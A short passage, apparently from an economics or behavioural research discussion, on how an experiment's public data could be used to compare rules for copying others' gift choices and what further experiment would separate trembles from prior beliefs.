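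The experiment's public data can help choose among the copying rules. A researcher could fit the two copying features to one of the groups that saw only the distribution of gifts and test the result on the other. With only two such groups, this would rule out poor models more reliably than it would identify the right one. Separating trembles from prior beliefs would also require a group of about 1,000 people who see the full distribution, and nobody has yet run that experiment.
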